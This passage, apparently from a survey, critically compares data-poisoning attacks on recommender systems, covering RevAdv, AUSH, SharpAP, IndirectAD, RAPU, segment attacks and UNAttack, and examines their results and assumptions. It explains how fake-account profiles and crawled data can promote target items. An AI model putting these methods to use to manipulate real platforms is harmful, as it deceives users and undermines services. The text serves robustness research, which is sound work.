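In their 2026 test, Xie and colleagues compared RevAdv with Li and colleagues' attack and also included model-agnostic attacks, all with 1% fake users. The victim used weighted matrix factorization, and so did the surrogate for attacks that need one, which means those attackers had guessed the algorithm correctly. Each fake user clicked as many items as the average real user. The table shows HR@20, the share of users who had at least one of five target items in their top 20.

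| Attack | Designed for | MovieLens 1M | Gowalla | Amazon books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0614 | 0.0119 | 0.00162 |
| Random | No model | 0.0620 | 0.0117 | 0.00163 |
| Popular | No model | 0.0630 | 0.0123 | 0.00175 |
| Co-visit | Co-visit recommenders | 0.0641 | 0.0125 | 0.00174 |
| Li and colleagues' | Matrix factorization | 0.0672 | 0.0128 | 0.00179 |
| AUSH | No model | 0.0731 | 0.0131 | 0.00175 |
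| RevAdv | Weighted matrix factorization | 0.0743 | 0.0135 | 0.00182 |

AUSH beat Li and colleagues' tailored attack on two of the three datasets. On the third, Amazon books, it did worse than their attack and no better than a simple attack that mixes popular and random items. On MovieLens, AUSH came within 0.0012 of RevAdv, a gap too small to mean much because results over ten runs varied by about 0.002 for AUSH and 0.004 for RevAdv.

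Whether an attack is agnostic or tailored therefore does not determine how strong it is. One reason is that a tailored attack can make poor use of information about the model. Li and colleagues' gradient leaves out much of the effect of fake ratings on training. They also designed their attack for star ratings, whereas this test used clicks. Other tailored attacks are stronger. DDSP, the best of the earlier attacks that Xie and colleagues tested, promotes the target together with items that users already prefer, and it reached 0.0771 on MovieLens.

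AUSH also uses far more data than the random attack, but it doesn't use knowledge of the model. Comparing a tailored attack with random profiles measures the combined benefit of knowing the data and knowing the model. AUSH achieved about 90% of RevAdv's lead over random profiles on MovieLens, 78% on Gowalla and 64% on the Amazon books. In these tests, an attacker could get most of the benefit of RevAdv without modelling the recommender.

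### Weak baselines and small numbers

Most published figures for agnostic attacks come from researchers who were introducing a rival attack and had little reason to make the older ones as strong as possible. In the random-walk experiment, for example, Fang and colleagues' bandwagon attack gave each fake user nine random filler items and one with a high average rating, such as 5, instead of using best-sellers. A film with a perfect average has probably been rated by very few people, so this filler may have linked the fake user to hardly anyone. This may explain why their bandwagon and random attacks gave almost the same results.

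That experiment also limited all the agnostic attacks to ten fillers, far fewer than the random attack needs according to Williams and colleagues. The limit is reasonable, since it applied to every attack and long profiles are conspicuous. But the agnostic attacks might have performed better with more fillers.

The way researchers report an advantage can also exaggerate it. Fang and colleagues say in their abstract that their attack can get an item recommended to 580 times more users. That figure is for unpopular items in the video data, where the attack raised the hit ratio from 0.0001 to 0.0576. The average attack raised it 323-fold in the same test, so the tailored attack's hit ratio was 1.8 times as high.

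The tailored attack's advantage also depends on the length of the recommendation list. With 3% fake users on MovieLens, the tailored attack was about 13 times as effective as the best agnostic one for the top five, but only twice as effective for the top 20. The ranking loss helps explain this, because it rewards the attacker for moving the target higher up the list as well as for getting it in.

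A large ratio can still describe a tiny effect. The 3.5-fold lead on MovieLens means that about 13 of 943 people saw the target after an attack with 28 fake users, compared with four after the best agnostic attack and two without an attack. In Xie and colleagues' test on Amazon books, RevAdv used 526 fake accounts to raise the number of people who saw any of five targets from about 85 to 96, among more than 52,000 users. That is nearly 50 fake accounts for each additional person.

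### Results from shared libraries

Several groups have tried to make comparisons fairer by running many attacks in the same software. *RecAD* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) criticised earlier studies for using different datasets, evaluation methods and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and tested eight attacks in a common framework. Some of the hand-made attacks made the target less likely to be recommended. On MovieLens 1M, the average attack reduced the target's HR@10 from 0.0050 to 0.0016. On Yelp reviews, all four hand-made attacks reduced it, from 0.0114 to 0.0078 or lower. A possible reason is that fake users also support their fillers, which compete with the target for places in the list.

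Wang, Ye and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that AUSH and RevAdv performed best on every dataset and measure. The table shows the results for Amazon games. WGAN, one of the attacks listed, is a neural network that imitates real users.

| Attack | HR@10 | HR@50 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.0000 | 0.0003 |
| Segment | 0.0397 | 0.0675 |
| WGAN | 0.1646 | 0.2043 |
| AUSH | 0.0583 | 0.4392 |
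| RevAdv | 0.0441 | 0.4278 |
| Leg-UP | 0.1847 | 0.2286 |

Leg-UP and WGAN were far ahead for the top ten recommendations, while AUSH and RevAdv were far ahead for the top 50. Leg-UP did poorly on Yelp, which Wang, Ye and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

The attackers in *RecAD* still had unequal access to the data. The hand-made attacks and WGAN had all of it, while AUSH, Leg-UP and RevAdv had only 20%. This should have favoured the hand-made attacks, although a random attack gains little from more data. RevAdv and Leg-UP generally improved with more data.

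A second library, *ARLib*, by Ma, Wang and Li, includes 14 attacks and ten recommenders. It labels the random and bandwagon attacks black-box, AUSH grey-box, and Li and colleagues' attack white-box. Shared software can give all of them the same data and number of accounts, but the attacks still need different information. Wang, Gao and colleagues introduced the library in a survey and compared the attacks, but they published the findings on the project's website instead of giving hit ratios in the survey.

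*Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024) criticises *ARLib* for converting attacks designed for ratings into attacks on click data, which may put those attacks at a disadvantage. It introduces a third library, ShillingREC, which handles both kinds of data, but its own test on clicks also includes AUSH, an attack designed for ratings. The table shows HR@50 from that test for two of the four victim models, matrix factorization and SGL. SGL is a graph neural network that also trains on altered copies of its graph. CiaoDVD is a small set of DVD ratings.

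| Victim | Data | No attack | Random | Bandwagon | AUSH | RevAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | MovieLens 100K | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0023 | 0.5434 | 0.4329 |
| | MovieLens 1M | 0.0076 | 0.0071 | 0.0020 | 0.4456 | 0.0062 |
| | CiaoDVD | 0.0022 | 0.0519 | 0.0303 | 0.1861 | 0.1126 |
| SGL | MovieLens 100K | 0 | 0 | 0.0011 | 0.0541 | 0.3281 |
| | MovieLens 1M | 0.0173 | 0.0109 | 0.0128 | 0.0180 | 0.0286 |
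| | CiaoDVD | 0 | 0.0065 | 0.0108 | 0.0065 | 0.4134 |

AUSH won every time when the victim model was matrix factorization, and RevAdv won every time when it was SGL. If a close fit to the victim decided the outcome, one would expect the reverse, because RevAdv usually computes its fake clicks on a matrix factorization model. The fit was not exact, however, because the matrix factorization victim here was trained differently, by comparing pairs of items.

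Against neural matrix factorization on CiaoDVD, even the crudest attacks could outperform RevAdv. The bandwagon attack put the target item in 96% of top-ten lists, compared with 63% for RevAdv. Random profiles put the target in 99% of top-50 lists but in no top-ten lists.

These attacks were very large, with one fake user for every five real ones, so the results are weak evidence of what a small attack can do. They are also hard to reconcile with Xie and colleagues' results. On MovieLens 1M, RevAdv almost tied with AUSH in their test. In the ShillingREC test, with 20 times the proportion of fake users, RevAdv left the target slightly worse off than no attack, while AUSH reached 45% of users. The two tests differ in attack size, number of targets and how the victim was trained. Any of these could explain the conflict, as could a difference in how the researchers implemented RevAdv.

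## How much strength is lost when the attacker's knowledge is wrong or incomplete?

An attacker who tailors false data to a recommender may be wrong about its settings or algorithm, or may have only some of its users' records. The one-factor example of matrix factorization, where the best filler rating depended on the penalty L, shows how much strength an attack can lose when the attacker assumes the wrong setting. The table gives the target's predicted rating for different filler ratings.

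| Filler rating | Prediction when L = 1 | Prediction when L = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No fake user | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 2.24 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.33 |

An attacker who believes that L is 1 will rate the filler 2. If L is really 4, the prediction rises by 0.77 instead of a possible 0.93, a loss of 18%. Believing that L is 4 when it is really 1 loses 25%. An attacker who doesn't know L should choose a rating of 3, which never loses more than about 7%, though it isn't the best choice for either value of L.

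An attack can lose much more strength when the attacker is wrong about the recommender's algorithm than when the attacker is wrong about a setting. Fang and colleagues' random-walk attack kept a clear lead over other attacks when the attacker guessed the wrong restart probability, but lost most of that lead when the recommender used matrix factorization.

### Overfitting to a surrogate

Xie and colleagues call this problem overfitting to the surrogate, because the fake data exploits features of the surrogate model that the victim does not share. To demonstrate it, they used RevAdv to generate fake clicks with a weighted matrix factorization as the surrogate, then gave the clicks to several recommenders trained on MovieLens 1M. The target items' HR@10 rose by 32% when the victim was also a weighted matrix factorization, but by only 16% on BPR, 18% on SGL and 22% on LightGCN, a graph neural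 network that repeatedly combines each user's embedding with those of the items they chose, and each item's with those of its users.

However, these figures reflect both how well the false data fits the victim and how easy the victim is to manipulate with any false data. In the same experiments, SimGCL, a graph neural network that adds random noise to embeddings during training, reversed the pattern. The attacker had not used this model, yet its HR@20 rose by 34%, compared with 21% for weighted matrix factorization. On Gowalla, HR@20 rose by 13% for weighted matrix factorization and 67% for LightGCN.

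It is fairer to keep the victim the same and change the surrogate, which is possible here because Xie and colleagues also ran the attack with LightGCN as the surrogate. The table shows HR@20 on MovieLens 1M, with the agnostic attack AUSH for reference. The table omits SimGCL because its hit ratio without an attack differs between the two experiments (0.0152 and 0.0242).

| Victim | No attack | AUSH | RevAdv computed on weighted matrix factorization | RevAdv computed on LightGCN |
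|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted matrix factorization | 0.0614 | 0.0731 | 0.0743 | 0.0703 |
| LightGCN | 0.0417 | 0.0485 | 0.0491 | 0.0532 |
| BPR | 0.0294 | 0.0315 | 0.0333 | 0.0311 |
| SGL | 0.0171 | 0.0181 | 0.0196 | 0.0182 |

Against LightGCN, the attack raised the hit ratio by 0.0115 with the right surrogate and by 0.0074 with the wrong one, so using the wrong surrogate reduced the gain by 36%. Against weighted matrix factorization, it reduced the gain by 31%. In both cases, the difference between the surrogates is no larger than the variation between runs.

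Losing a third of the gain was enough to remove RevAdv's advantage over AUSH, an agnostic attack. With LightGCN as the surrogate, RevAdv did slightly worse than AUSH against weighted matrix factorization and BPR, and about the same against SGL. With weighted matrix factorization as the surrogate, it stayed slightly ahead of AUSH against every victim on all three datasets.

A surrogate that resembles the victim does not always produce a stronger attack. SGL extends LightGCN, but fake clicks computed on LightGCN worked less well against SGL than those computed on weighted matrix factorization. Xie and colleagues suggest that attacks computed on LightGCN overfit to the way it combines embeddings across distant parts of the graph. This could explain the poor results on the two matrix factorization models, but it fits the SGL result less well, because SGL combines embeddings in much the same way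 as LightGCN.

### Computing the attack against a worse model

Xie and colleagues propose a remedy, SharpAP, which resembles choosing 3 stars in the example. The attacker looks for false data that still works if the model turns out to be somewhat less favourable than the surrogate. The idea comes from sharpness-aware minimisation, a method of training models so that small changes in their parameters do little harm. SharpAP can be added to any attack that uses a surrogate and a gradient:

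1. Train the surrogate on the real and false data together, which gives the parameters θ*.
2. Calculate g, the slope of the attack loss A with respect to those parameters.
3. Move the parameters a distance ε in the direction in which the attack loss rises fastest, to θ* + ε × g/|g|. This gives roughly the worst model for the attacker within that distance.
4. Using the worse model, calculate how the attack loss would respond to each fake click, and update the clicks to reduce it.
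5. Keep each fake user's N highest values as clicks, and return to step 1.

The extra work is small. On MovieLens 1M, adding SharpAP increased RevAdv's running time from 465 to 483 seconds.

Xie and colleagues justify the method with an upper limit on the attack loss for the victim. They assume that the victim's parameters, θᵥ, lie within a distance ε of the surrogate's, and that the slope of A changes at a rate of no more than S. Then

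A(θᵥ) ≤ A(θ*) + ε|g| + Sε²/2.

If the slope stayed constant, moving a distance ε could raise the attack loss by at most ε|g|. The last term allows for changes in the slope. RevAdv reduces only the first term, so it may find false data that works well on the surrogate but fails after a small shift in the parameters. SharpAP reduces approximately the sum of the first two terms.

The derivation is correct, but it assumes that the two sets of parameters lie close together, which is doubtful. Xie and colleagues argue that the assumption is reasonable because different recommenders fit embeddings to the same data. In matrix factorization, however, the predictions depend only on the products of users' and items' embeddings, and the penalty depends only on the embeddings' lengths. Rotating all the embeddings together changes neither, so two equally good training runs can end with parameters that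 are far apart.

Reversing the sign of every number in the embeddings also leaves every prediction unchanged. The MovieLens test has roughly 9,300 users and films, so if each embedding has length 1, this reversal would move the parameters a distance of about 190, whereas Xie and colleagues set ε to 0.05.

A weaker assumption would require only that some rotation of the victim's parameters lies near the surrogate's. Even then, a distance of 0.05 spread evenly over 9,300 embeddings would let each differ from the surrogate's by only about 0.0005, which seems far too little for a model trained with a different loss. The formula also uses the same function A for both models, but LightGCN combines embeddings before multiplying them, so the same parameters would give different predictions and a different attack loss.

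The limit therefore gives little reason to expect an attack to transfer between different algorithms, and the evidence for SharpAP comes from the experiments. The table shows how much each attack raised HR@20 on MovieLens 1M compared with no attack, when the surrogate was weighted matrix factorization.

| Victim | Rise from RevAdv | Rise from RevAdv with SharpAP |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted matrix factorization | 0.0129 | 0.0169 |
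| BPR | 0.0039 | 0.0140 |
| LightGCN | 0.0074 | 0.0225 |
| SGL | 0.0025 | 0.0058 |
| SimGCL | 0.0051 | 0.0082 |

On BPR, SharpAP raised the hit ratio from RevAdv's 0.0333 to 0.0434. With 60 fake accounts among about 6,000 users, RevAdv got a target item into the top 20 for about 23 more people than before the attack, and SharpAP did so for about 84 more. Xie and colleagues write that SharpAP boosts HR@20 by 48% on BPR and 27% on weighted matrix factorization "when using RevAdv as the base model". Those percentages compare SharpAP with no attack, and the increases over RevAdv are 30% and 5%.

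Better transfer may not be the only reason for the improvement. In the one-factor example, hedging against a wrong guess made the attack slightly weaker when the guess was right, but SharpAP made the attack stronger even on the surrogate's own algorithm. Tang and colleagues suggested that a slightly inaccurate gradient can help an attacker escape a poor local optimum, and moving the parameters before calculating the gradient might have a similar effect.

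The results on LightGCN also point to a better search. SharpAP's clicks reached 0.0642 against LightGCN when the attacker computed them on weighted matrix factorization, but 0.0608 when computed on LightGCN itself. If fit to the victim were the main factor, the second figure should be higher.

SharpAP's published results on weighted matrix factorization and BPR are the same to four decimal places whichever surrogate the attacker used. Averages over ten runs would rarely match this closely, so one set of figures may be a copying error.

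SharpAP was also less effective at promoting unpopular items. When Xie and colleagues chose targets from the least popular 80% of films, HR@20 on BPR was 0.0029 (about 17 people) without an attack, 0.0041 (about 25) with RevAdv and 0.0048 (about 29) with SharpAP.

### A pattern meant to work on any model

Mao and colleagues' attack, IndirectAD, instead handles an unknown victim by relying on a pattern in the data that most recommenders should learn. Suppose an attacker wants a recommender to suggest an obscure cookbook to readers of crime fiction. Promoting it directly is hard because these readers have shown no interest in anything similar. But a crime novel may already be close to entering their recommendations. The attacker promotes this novel, called the trigger item, and makes each fake user choose both books. A recommender that learns from co-occurrence should then associate the two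 books and recommend the cookbook to the same readers.

The attacker still uses a surrogate to choose the trigger and the remaining clicks. For each candidate trigger, the attacker runs one round of optimisation and measures how far the attack loss falls. The candidate with the largest fall is the easiest to promote, at least on the surrogate. The attacker then optimises the fake profiles to minimise

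α × (the attack loss for the target) + (1 − α) × (the attack loss for the trigger).

Mao and colleagues set α to 0.5, but values from 0.1 to 0.9 gave similar results, so the attacker doesn't need access to the victim to tune α.

The experiments tested a wrong model and missing data together. The attacker trained a weighted matrix factorization on half of the users, and the victim then trained on all the users plus the fake ones. The other victims were ItemAE, an autoencoder that reconstructs all of an item's clicks, and Mult-VAE, a variational autoencoder that reconstructs all of a user's clicks. The table shows the percentage of a chosen group of users who had the target in their top 20, before and after the attack. The attacker calculated the attack sizes, 0.1% and 0.05%, from the half of the users it had data for.

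| Data | Fake users | Weighted matrix factorization | ItemAE | Mult-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 10 | 0 → 1.14 | 0 → 0.76 | 0 → 0.76 |
| | 5 | 0 → 0.38 | 0 → 0.10 | 0 → 0.48 |
| Amazon arts | 9 | 0.01 → 0.73 | 0.01 → 0.11 | 0.05 → 0.78 |
| | 4 | 0.01 → 0.03 | 0.02 → 0.02 | 0.08 → 0.17 |
| Steam games | 15 | 0 → 0.83 | 0 → 0.94 | 0 → 0.94 |
| | 7 | 0 → 0.83 | 0 → 0.24 | 0 → 0.12 |
| MovieLens 1M | 3 | 5.36 → 6.51 | 5.78 → 6.20 | 6.41 → 6.72 |
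| | 1 | 5.82 → 6.20 | 5.57 → 5.99 | 7.04 → 7.25 |

Mao and colleagues' claim that the attack transfers "without significant loss of effectiveness" fits only some of their results. On Amazon arts, the attack did better on Mult-VAE than on the surrogate's own algorithm. But with seven fake users on Steam, the hit ratio was seven times as high on weighted matrix factorization as on Mult-VAE.

Such differences may mean little because so few people are involved. The book results are all multiples of 1/1,050, which suggests there were 1,050 readers. If so, ten fake accounts got the target into the top 20 for 12 people on weighted matrix factorization and for eight on each of the other two models. With five accounts, the numbers were four, one and five.

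The MovieLens results with a single fake user are even less certain. The hit ratio without an attack should be the same in both MovieLens rows, but for Mult-VAE it is 6.41% in one and 7.04% in the other. That difference is three times the rise after the attack with one fake user.

The comparison with RevAdv is also inconsistent. In the main experiments, RevAdv had almost no effect at these attack sizes. But a later test on Amazon books used randomly chosen target users and weighted matrix factorization as both surrogate and victim. In that test, RevAdv reached 0.31% with ten fake users, while IndirectAD reached 0.74%. With five fake users, RevAdv reached 0.15% and IndirectAD 0.19%, a gap no larger than the variation between runs.

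There is better evidence that the trigger itself helps. Mao and colleagues also tried a simpler method, picking as the trigger an item that ranked much higher for the chosen group than for everyone else. With ten fake users on Amazon books, this reached 0.53% on weighted matrix factorization and 0.50% on ItemAE, where RevAdv had reached zero. Choosing the trigger by optimisation roughly doubled the first figure and raised the second by half. An attacker can therefore get much of the benefit from the pattern without finding the best trigger for a particular model.

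IndirectAD works best when the target users have similar tastes. In the main experiments on weighted matrix factorization, ten fake accounts achieved a hit ratio of 0.40% among a randomly chosen third of the book dataset's users, and five fake accounts achieved 0.012%, which is less than one person on average. The attacker also needs data from the same service or a closely related one. Mao and colleagues expect weaker transfer if the only available data is from an unrelated service, but they did not test this.

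### Missing and altered records

Even a perfect surrogate model will learn the wrong embeddings if its data is wrong. A service may hide some users' records or add false ones to protect their privacy, and the attacker may fail to collect others. Zhang, Tian and colleagues proposed two attacks for these conditions, RAPU-G and RAPU-R, in *Data Poisoning Attack against Recommender System Using Incomplete and Perturbed Data* (2021).

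RAPU-G estimates which records are genuine and relies on those when it trains the surrogate. A genuine click should agree with the surrogate's prediction for that user and item, whereas an altered record should look like a random draw around the overall average. The probability that a record r is genuine is

G × N(r; prediction) / [G × N(r; prediction) + (1 − G) × N(r; average)],

where G is the estimated share of genuine records for that user and item, and N(r; m) is the height at r of a normal curve centred on m.

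For example, suppose G is 0.8, the curve has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the average is 0.06. A recorded click has a value of 1. If the surrogate predicts 0.9, the probability that the click is genuine is 0.998. If it predicts 0, the probability falls to 0.68. RAPU-G treats blanks in a similar way, since some may be clicks that the service removed. It alternates between updating these estimates and training the surrogate.

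RAPU-R trains the surrogate once instead of repeatedly. It calculates how the target's embedding would have to move to get closer to the target users' embeddings. It then calculates what embedding a fake user would need to pull the target in that direction, and which fillers would produce that embedding. It chooses fillers only from the most popular 10% of items, because enough of their records remain for the surrogate to estimate their embeddings well. RAPU-R ran more than ten times as fast as RevAdv.

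Zhang, Tian and colleagues tested both attacks using data with 90% as many genuine records as the original, plus another 10% that were false. The surrogate was a weighted matrix factorization. The table shows HR@50 for five target items with 3% fake users. "Popular" is again the mix of popular and random fillers. Generalized matrix factorization is a neural recommender based on multiplying embeddings.

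| Data | Victim | No attack | Popular | RevAdv | RAPU-G | RAPU-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | Weighted matrix factorization | 0.054 | 0.073 | 0.078 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| | Generalized matrix factorization | 0.081 | 0.161 | 0.184 | 0.186 | 0.172 |
| | LightGCN | 0.068 | 0.082 | 0.099 | 0.114 | 0.091 |
| Amazon video | Weighted matrix factorization | 0.007 | 0.095 | 0.130 | 0.148 | 0.121 |
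| | Generalized matrix factorization | 0.037 | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.174 | 0.136 |
| | LightGCN | 0.023 | 0.152 | 0.272 | 0.393 | 0.264 |

RevAdv still beat the simple attack in every row, so a modest number of bad records did not remove the benefit of a surrogate. But when Zhang, Tian and colleagues increased the share of false records to 20% and attacked weighted matrix factorization on MovieLens, RevAdv did no better than simpler attacks, while RAPU-G still clearly beat them. When they removed records instead, RAPU-G's results against the other two victim models hardly changed, but RevAdv's got worse.

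RAPU-G's lead over RevAdv may not come entirely from identifying genuine records, because RAPU-G also uses a different attack loss and favours popular fillers. However, when Xie and colleagues later tested RAPU with all the real data, its lead almost disappeared. On MovieLens 1M with weighted matrix factorization, its HR@20 was 0.0761, compared with 0.0743 for RevAdv. This suggests that the method helps mainly when the data is poor, although the two tests also differed in other ways.

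### What an attacker can learn by crawling

Attackers who have no copy of the data can try to collect it by crawling the site, or using a program to visit its pages. A product page lists the people who reviewed the product, and a reviewer's page lists the other products that person has reviewed. Sites try to stop crawlers by setting tests that are hard for a program to pass and by blocking the addresses the requests come from. *On the Feasibility of Crawling-based Attacks against Recommender Systems*, by Aiolli, Conti and colleagues, extends a 2020 study and simulates crawls of seven datasets to see how much an attacker could learn from a small number of pages.

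Visiting pages at random revealed little, but visiting the pages with the most reviews first usually revealed more than 60% of all ratings in the smaller datasets. Many shops display the number of reviews in their search results, so a crawler can follow this order without opening every page.

Aiolli and colleagues then checked how many of a user's or item's nearest neighbours the attacker could identify from the collected ratings. The best crawls recovered up to 90% of a neighbourhood on a small dataset and up to 65% on a mid-size one. Starting at a user's page and visiting everything close to it first was often a good way to find that user's neighbours, even though it revealed fewer ratings overall.

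Ratings collected by visiting 0.5% of a site's pages were usually not enough for a successful attack. The attacker used them to create fake users, equal in number to 5% of the real ones, and attacked a neighbour-based recommender. All the attacks were model-agnostic: random, average, two versions of bandwagon, and one that copied real profiles. On FilmTrust, a film site with about 1,500 users, they worked with every crawling method except random visits, but they failed on the larger datasets. Where Aiolli and colleagues measured the target item's predicted rating, it rose by about one point, which was rarely enough to get the item into the top ten.

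None of the attacks worked on BookCrossing, a small set of book ratings, even when the attacker had all the data, so missing knowledge can't explain the failure.

The limit on crawling was also very strict compared with the number of fake accounts. MovieLens 1M has 9,731 users and films in total, so 0.5% is about 49 pages, but an attacker who can register about 300 accounts, as this one did, could probably visit far more. On the other hand, in the simulation a single visit reveals every rating of a film, while a real site might spread thousands of reviews over many pages.

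Aiolli and colleagues did not test tailored attacks, so it is unclear whether a surrogate trained on crawled data would do better. The RAPU experiments can't settle this, because they removed records at random and kept most of them. A crawl that starts with the most reviewed pages collects many ratings of popular items and few of obscure ones. The attacker might be able to choose popular fillers from this data, as RAPU-R does, but would learn little about a new or unpopular target.

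## What weak points do tailored attacks expose in neighbour-based and co-visit recommenders?

Neighbour-based and co-visit recommenders depend on short lists, such as the users most similar to a given user or the products that people view along with a given product. An attacker who knows how a recommender compiles such a list can work out how to get a fake user or a target item onto it.

### Linking the target to one group's favourites

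Mobasher and colleagues designed the segment attack to work against item-based filtering, which resists the average attack. They started from the "favourite item" attack, in which each fake user gives top ratings to the target and to the items that one person likes. This works against item-based and user-based filtering, but the attacker has to know each victim's tastes and build new profiles for them.

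The segment attack aims at a group of users, such as horror fans, whose favourite films anyone can look up. Each fake user gives top ratings to the target film and a few of those favourites, and the lowest rating to other films.

The reason it works lies in how the recommender measures the similarity of two films, i and j:

s(i, j) = [the sum over users u of d(u, i) × d(u, j)] / [√(the sum of d(u, i)²) × √(the sum of d(u, j)²)],

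where d(u, i) is user u's rating of film i minus u's average rating. Suppose two real users have rated three films. The table gives their ratings, with d in brackets, and those of two possible fake users. Each fake user also rates five other films, all 3 in the average attack and all 1 in the segment attack.

| | Target | Horror film | Comedy | User's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real user 1 | 2 (−1) | 5 (+2) | 2 (−1) | 3 |
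| Real user 2 | 4 (+1) | 1 (−2) | 4 (+1) | 3 |
| Fake user, average attack | 5 (+1.75) | 3 (−0.25) | 3 (−0.25) | 3.25 |
| Fake user, segment attack | 5 (+3) | 5 (+3) | 1 (−1) | 2 |

A horror fan has given the horror film a 5 and the comedy a 2. The recommender ignores negative similarities, so it predicts the fan's rating of the target film from whichever of the two has a positive similarity to the target.

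| Fake users added | Similarity of target to horror film | Similarity of target to comedy | Prediction for the horror fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.00 | 1.00 | 2 |
| One, average attack | −0.69 | 0.48 | 2 |
| One, segment attack | 0.37 | −0.17 | 5 |

The average attack's fake user rates both other films close to its own average rating, so it adds almost nothing to the top of the formula. The segment attack's fake user adds 3 × 3 = 9 for the horror film, which outweighs the −4 from the real users. With ten times as many real users of the same two types, the attacker would need five fake users to make that similarity positive.

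The low ratings are essential because a fake user who rated only the target and the horror film, and gave both a 5, would have an average of 5. Both values of d would then be zero, and the fake user would have no effect. This may be why Mobasher and colleagues got their best results when they gave the remaining films the lowest possible rating.

The attack also lowers the target's predicted rating for part of the audience. For someone who gave the comedy a 5 and the horror film a 1, the prediction falls from 5 to 1.

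Mobasher and colleagues tested the segment attack on MovieLens 100K with 50 target films. They defined horror fans as users who had given a 4 or 5 to three of five films: *Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*. With a 1% attack, about nine fake accounts, the target film appeared in a much larger share of horror fans' recommendation lists than of users' lists in general, although its share rose there too. The paper plots these hit ratios without listing them, but the chart scales indicate the difference. Against item-based filtering, the average attack's hit ratio stayed below 0.03 even for lists of 50 films, while the scale of the segment attack's chart goes up to 0.6.

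A similar test with fans of Harrison Ford's films confirmed the result. The attack was stronger when the group shared more favourites, but two were enough for a strong effect. But these tests favour the attacker, because the fake users praised the same films that defined the group. The attack might work less well on horror fans who love horror films other than the ones the fake users praised.

An attacker tailors the segment attack by reasoning instead of computation. They have to know that the site compares items, but they don't need a surrogate model or any individual user's ratings.

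### Getting onto the list of nearest users

UNAttack, from Chen, Xu and colleagues' *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems*, is a computed attack on user-based filtering. The recommender they attacked finds the 30 users most similar to Alice, then scores each item by adding up similarity × rating over those of the 30 who have rated it.

This design is harder to attack than Lam and Riedl's, because a fake user competes for the 30 places with everybody, not only with people who have rated the target. The target must then outscore the items already in Alice's top 20. UNAttack's loss has one part for each of these obstacles. For a real user u, a fake user f and a target t, it is

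(1 − λ) × the sum over u's neighbours v of σ(s(u, v) − s(u, f))
+ λ × the sum over the items i in u's top 20 of σ(p(u, i) − p(u, t)),

where s is the similarity between two users, p is an item's score, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The first line falls as the fake user overtakes Alice's neighbours, and the second as the target overtakes the items in her list. The attacker then builds the fake users one at a time to reduce this loss, as in Fang and colleagues' random-walk attack.

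Chen and colleagues report that getting the fake user among the neighbours matters more than raising the target's score. This finding is uncertain because their text and formula are inconsistent about which setting of λ leaves out which part.

They also gave the same fake users to two recommenders that don't use neighbour lists, BPR and neural matrix factorization. The table shows HR@20 for randomly chosen targets with 2% fake users.

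| Data | Victim | No attack | Best agnostic attack | Co-visit attack | UNAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FilmTrust | User-based | 0.0058 | 0.0107 | 0.0314 | 0.1274 |
| | BPR | 0.0012 | 0.0079 | 0.2164 | 0.2565 |
| | Neural matrix factorization | 0.0011 | 0.0317 | 0.0981 | 0.2223 |
| MovieLens 100K | User-based | 0.0057 | 0.0057 | 0.0469 | 0.0911 |
| | BPR | 0.0052 | 0.0176 | 0.0189 | 0.0247 |
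| | Neural matrix factorization | 0.0079 | 0.0158 | 0.0169 | 0.0247 |
| Amazon video | User-based | 0.0036 | 0.0485 | 0.1035 | 0.1794 |
| | BPR | 0.0033 | 0.0132 | 0.3443 | 0.4082 |
| | Neural matrix factorization | 0.0055 | 0.0653 | 0.1657 | 0.3260 |

Against the user-based recommender, UNAttack's hit ratio on the two sparse datasets was four to twelve times that of the best agnostic attack. On MovieLens, the agnostic attacks had no measurable effect. As in Fang and colleagues' tests, the bandwagon attack used highly rated items instead of popular ones, which probably weakened it.

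The scoring rule helps explain why MovieLens is harder to attack. Suppose 15 of Alice's 30 neighbours gave some film a 4 and each has a similarity of 0.4 to her. The film scores 15 × 0.4 × 4 = 24. A fake neighbour with the same similarity adds only 0.4 × 5 = 2 to the target's score, so the attacker needs at least 13 fake neighbours on Alice's list for the target to overtake the film.

The results fit this. On MovieLens, increasing the number of fake users from 9 to 19 made the rise in the hit ratio about six times as large. On FilmTrust, where few neighbours have rated the same film, doubling the number of fake users made the rise only about 50% larger.

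Surprisingly, UNAttack's fake users did better against BPR and the neural model than against the recommender they were built for on the two sparse datasets, though they lost most of their effect on MovieLens. Chen and colleagues suggest that different recommenders learn similar correlations from the same data. But the co-visit attack, in which fake users rate items that people often rate along with the target, achieved 84% of UNAttack's hit ratio on BPR for both sparse datasets. Much of the benefit there may therefore come from choosing filler items that people already rate along with the target, which does not require a model of neighbour lists.

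One comparison in the table is doubtful. Against BPR on the Amazon data, the average attack reached 0.0875 with 1% fake users but only 0.0131 with 2%. If the lower figure is a misprint or the result of unstable training, UNAttack's lead over the agnostic attacks could be less than fivefold, not the 31-fold implied by the table.

### Does Euclidean similarity resist attack?

By default, these tests used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two users' lists of ratings. Chen and colleagues also tried Pearson correlation and a similarity based on Euclidean distance, which measures how far apart the two lists are. All the attacks, including the agnostic ones, did worse against the Euclidean version. The researchers concluded that it is more robust because fake users' lists can easily point in the same direction as real users' lists but remain far from them, though they did not test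 this explanation separately.

A small calculation suggests a less reassuring reason. Suppose that blanks count as zeros, as they do in the paper's cosine formula, and that everyone gives a 4 to whatever they rate. If two users have rated a and b items, with c of them in common, then

cosine similarity = c / √(ab), and squared distance = 16 × (a + b − 2c).

The table compares three accounts with a real user who has rated ten items.

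| Account | Cosine similarity | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fake user with ten ratings, three in common | 0.3 | 224 |
| Newcomer with two ratings, none in common | 0 | 192 |
| Account that has rated only the target | 0 | 176 |

By distance, the newcomer is closer to the real user than the fake user is, despite having nothing in common with them. The same rule would rank people who have rated almost nothing above real people with similar tastes. Euclidean similarity may therefore keep out fake users by choosing poor neighbours in general. Chen and colleagues don't report how accurate the resulting recommendations were.

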